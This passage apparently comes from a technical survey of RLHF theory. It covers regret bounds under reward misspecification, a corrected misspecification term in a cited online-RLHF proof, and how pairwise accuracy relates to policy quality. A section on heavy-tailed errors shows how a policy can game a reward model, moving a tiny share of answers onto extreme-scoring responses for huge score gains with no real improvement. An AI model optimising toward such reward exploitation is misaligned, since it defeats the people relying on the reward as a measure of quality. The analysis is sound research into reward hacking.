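The indicator 1{·} is 1 where the two rewards differ enough to meet the threshold τ and 0 elsewhere. In the example, suppose τ = 3ε = 0.15. The two rewards differ by 0.05 on the 99% of responses where the second is exact, so the second reward's small advantage there no longer counts. They differ by more than 0.4 on the other 1%, where the first reward fits much better, so the method chooses the first.

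With unlimited data, the error of the chosen reward is below τ + ε on all responses that the data source can produce, except for a set of probability zero. For τ = 3ε, this bound is 4ε, with no coverage factor. With n data points, the squared error under the new policy also includes a term of order C log|R| / n, the usual extra error from learning on data from another distribution.

This result doesn't conflict with the ε√d lower bound, because disagreement-based regression requires data that include every response the policy may give, whereas the linear learners use features to estimate rewards for responses they have never tried. It also doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' lower bound, because the worst-case error in their construction, √(2Cm), or 0.245 in the example above, already includes the coverage factor.

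For neural reward models, the method has practical drawbacks. It requires a search over pairs of networks, which is harder than ordinary training, and the basic version needs an upper bound on ε to set τ. Amortila and colleagues give an extension that adapts to an unknown ε. They analyse numerical labels, so RLHF would need a version of the method for comparisons.

### Bounds for RLHF without realizability

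The coverage argument gives a bound for standard RLHF. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some member of the class matches the true reward differences with a root-mean-square error of at most ε over comparisons drawn from the reference policy. With unlimited data, training finds the member with the lowest log loss, which may not be the member closest to the true reward. For reward differences between −1 and 1, the expected excess log loss is between 0.098 and 0.125 times the squared error in the difference. The fitted reward differences therefore have a mean squared error of at most 1.27ε², only slightly above the ε² bound for the closest member.

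The KL penalty keeps both the learned and the best policy within a factor e^η of the reference policy, as the section on online RLHF explained. Substituting this for the coverage constants gives

regularised regret ≤ 1.6 · e^(η/2) · ε.

At η = 1, the regret bound is about 2.6ε, so a class with an approximation error of 0.05 has a regret of at most 0.13. At η = 10, the bound is about 240ε, which guarantees a regret below 1 only if ε is below 0.0042. The worst-case regret from a given approximation error is therefore much larger when the penalty is weak.

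*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) analyses linear rewards and policies that are linear in known features before normalisation. When the true reward is not linear, the paper's bound for RLHF also includes a constant approximation error that more comparisons do not remove.

Hong and colleagues study the online case with observed rewards. They let the learner know the worst-case error ε in advance and add it to the exploration bonus, so that the optimistic score still exceeds the true reward. They also suggest running several copies with different guesses for ε when it is unknown, and choosing between them as data arrive. Their theorem states a regret of order

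η · [ d_E log( |R|T/δ ) + Tε² ],

where d_E is the version of the eluder dimension used in guarantees for online RLHF. The second term is the cost of misspecification. At η = 1 and ε = 0.05 it would be only 0.0025 per round.

This figure is too optimistic, because the proof omits a factor when it adds up the squared bonuses. The uncertainty about each response depends on how much two rewards can disagree on past data and both remain plausible. Under misspecification, the total squared disagreement allowed must be of order Tε², and the sum of the squared bonuses grows in proportion to it. With the factor restored, the misspecification term becomes η d_E Tε². For a linear head, d_E is about d up to a logarithm, so the term is of order ηdε² per round. At η = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 4,096, this is about 10, which is uninformative because the regret is at most 2 per round.

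Some dependence on the dimension d is unavoidable. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among k responses, the KL penalty is at most log(k)/η per round. With a well-chosen η, the stated bound would then imply an ordinary regret of about 2ε√(log k) per round. For some values of d and ε, this is below the lower bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove. The corrected bound gives about 2ε√(d log k), which is consistent with their results.

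With greedy sampling, the bound again doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, but it includes a factor exponential in η. Extending the proof in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, by Wang, Hong and Wang, to this case gives a loss of order ηe^(2η)ε² per round. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.018 at η = 1 and ε = 0.05.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

All these bounds assume bounded rewards, so the reward model's error is bounded too. If the error is unbounded, the KL penalty may not protect the policy at all. Hong and colleagues note that their theory does not cover heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large values are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution.

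Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the reward model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, for every t above 1, because of errors unrelated to the true reward. A policy can move a small share of its answers onto responses with extreme scores:

| Share of answers moved | Score of those answers, at least | KL divergence from the reference policy | Rise in average score, about |
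|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.128 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000,000 | 0.003 | 10,000 |

In successive rows of the table, the average score rises without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The true reward barely changes, because the policy still answers almost every prompt as before. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any value of β, and optimising it yields an enormous score but no real improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this result for heavy-tailed errors in general.

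If the tail falls exponentially, the KL divergence needed to reach a score grows in proportion to the score, so a large enough β stops the process. For Gaussian errors, any positive β does. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring, although such tests can easily miss extremely rare responses. A real reward model also gives finite scores to a finite number of texts, so the objective always has a maximum. But as the example with one bad response in 2,500 showed, a bounded error can still dominate the policy when the KL penalty is weak.

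### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

A more accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy without any unusual responses. Lee and colleagues construct an example with two equally common prompts, two responses to each and two candidate rewards:

| | Prompt 1, response A | Prompt 1, response B | Prompt 2, response A | Prompt 2, response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
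| Candidate 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

Response A is better for both prompts, but the data contain three times as many B responses as A responses for prompt 1, and the reverse for prompt 2. Since prompt 1 has much higher rewards, B looks better on average, and candidate 2 ranks B above A. Candidate 2 has a mean squared error of 0.105, compared with 0.281 for candidate 1, so a learner that fits the rewards directly chooses candidate 2 and gives the worse response to every prompt. A learner that fits the reward differences chooses candidate 1, which has the right differences.

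Comparisons avoid this failure because they contain no information about a prompt's overall reward level. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that differences also matter for real responses. They used three existing reward models to label responses from Llama-3.2-3B and trained linear scorers on the labels. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, scorers trained on differences selected better responses than scorers trained on the labels themselves, under all three reward models.

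Pairwise accuracy does not depend on a prompt's overall reward level, but it counts every pair equally. Suppose a reward model puts the best of ten responses first and the other nine in reverse order. It orders only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 20%, yet a greedy policy always picks the best response. The model in the example with rare bad responses had an accuracy of 99.92% and led to a much worse policy. The policy depends on whether the reward model is right about the responses near the top of its ranking. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with story-writing policies, agreement on a fixed set of stories was also a poor guide to the policy that a reward model would train.

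Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee a good policy if the scores are too close together, because shrinking a reward has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the scores vary little among the responses the current policy produces, the objective is nearly flat and improvement during training can be extremely slow, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate model with more varied scores can then train a better policy in the same time. The variation depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another.
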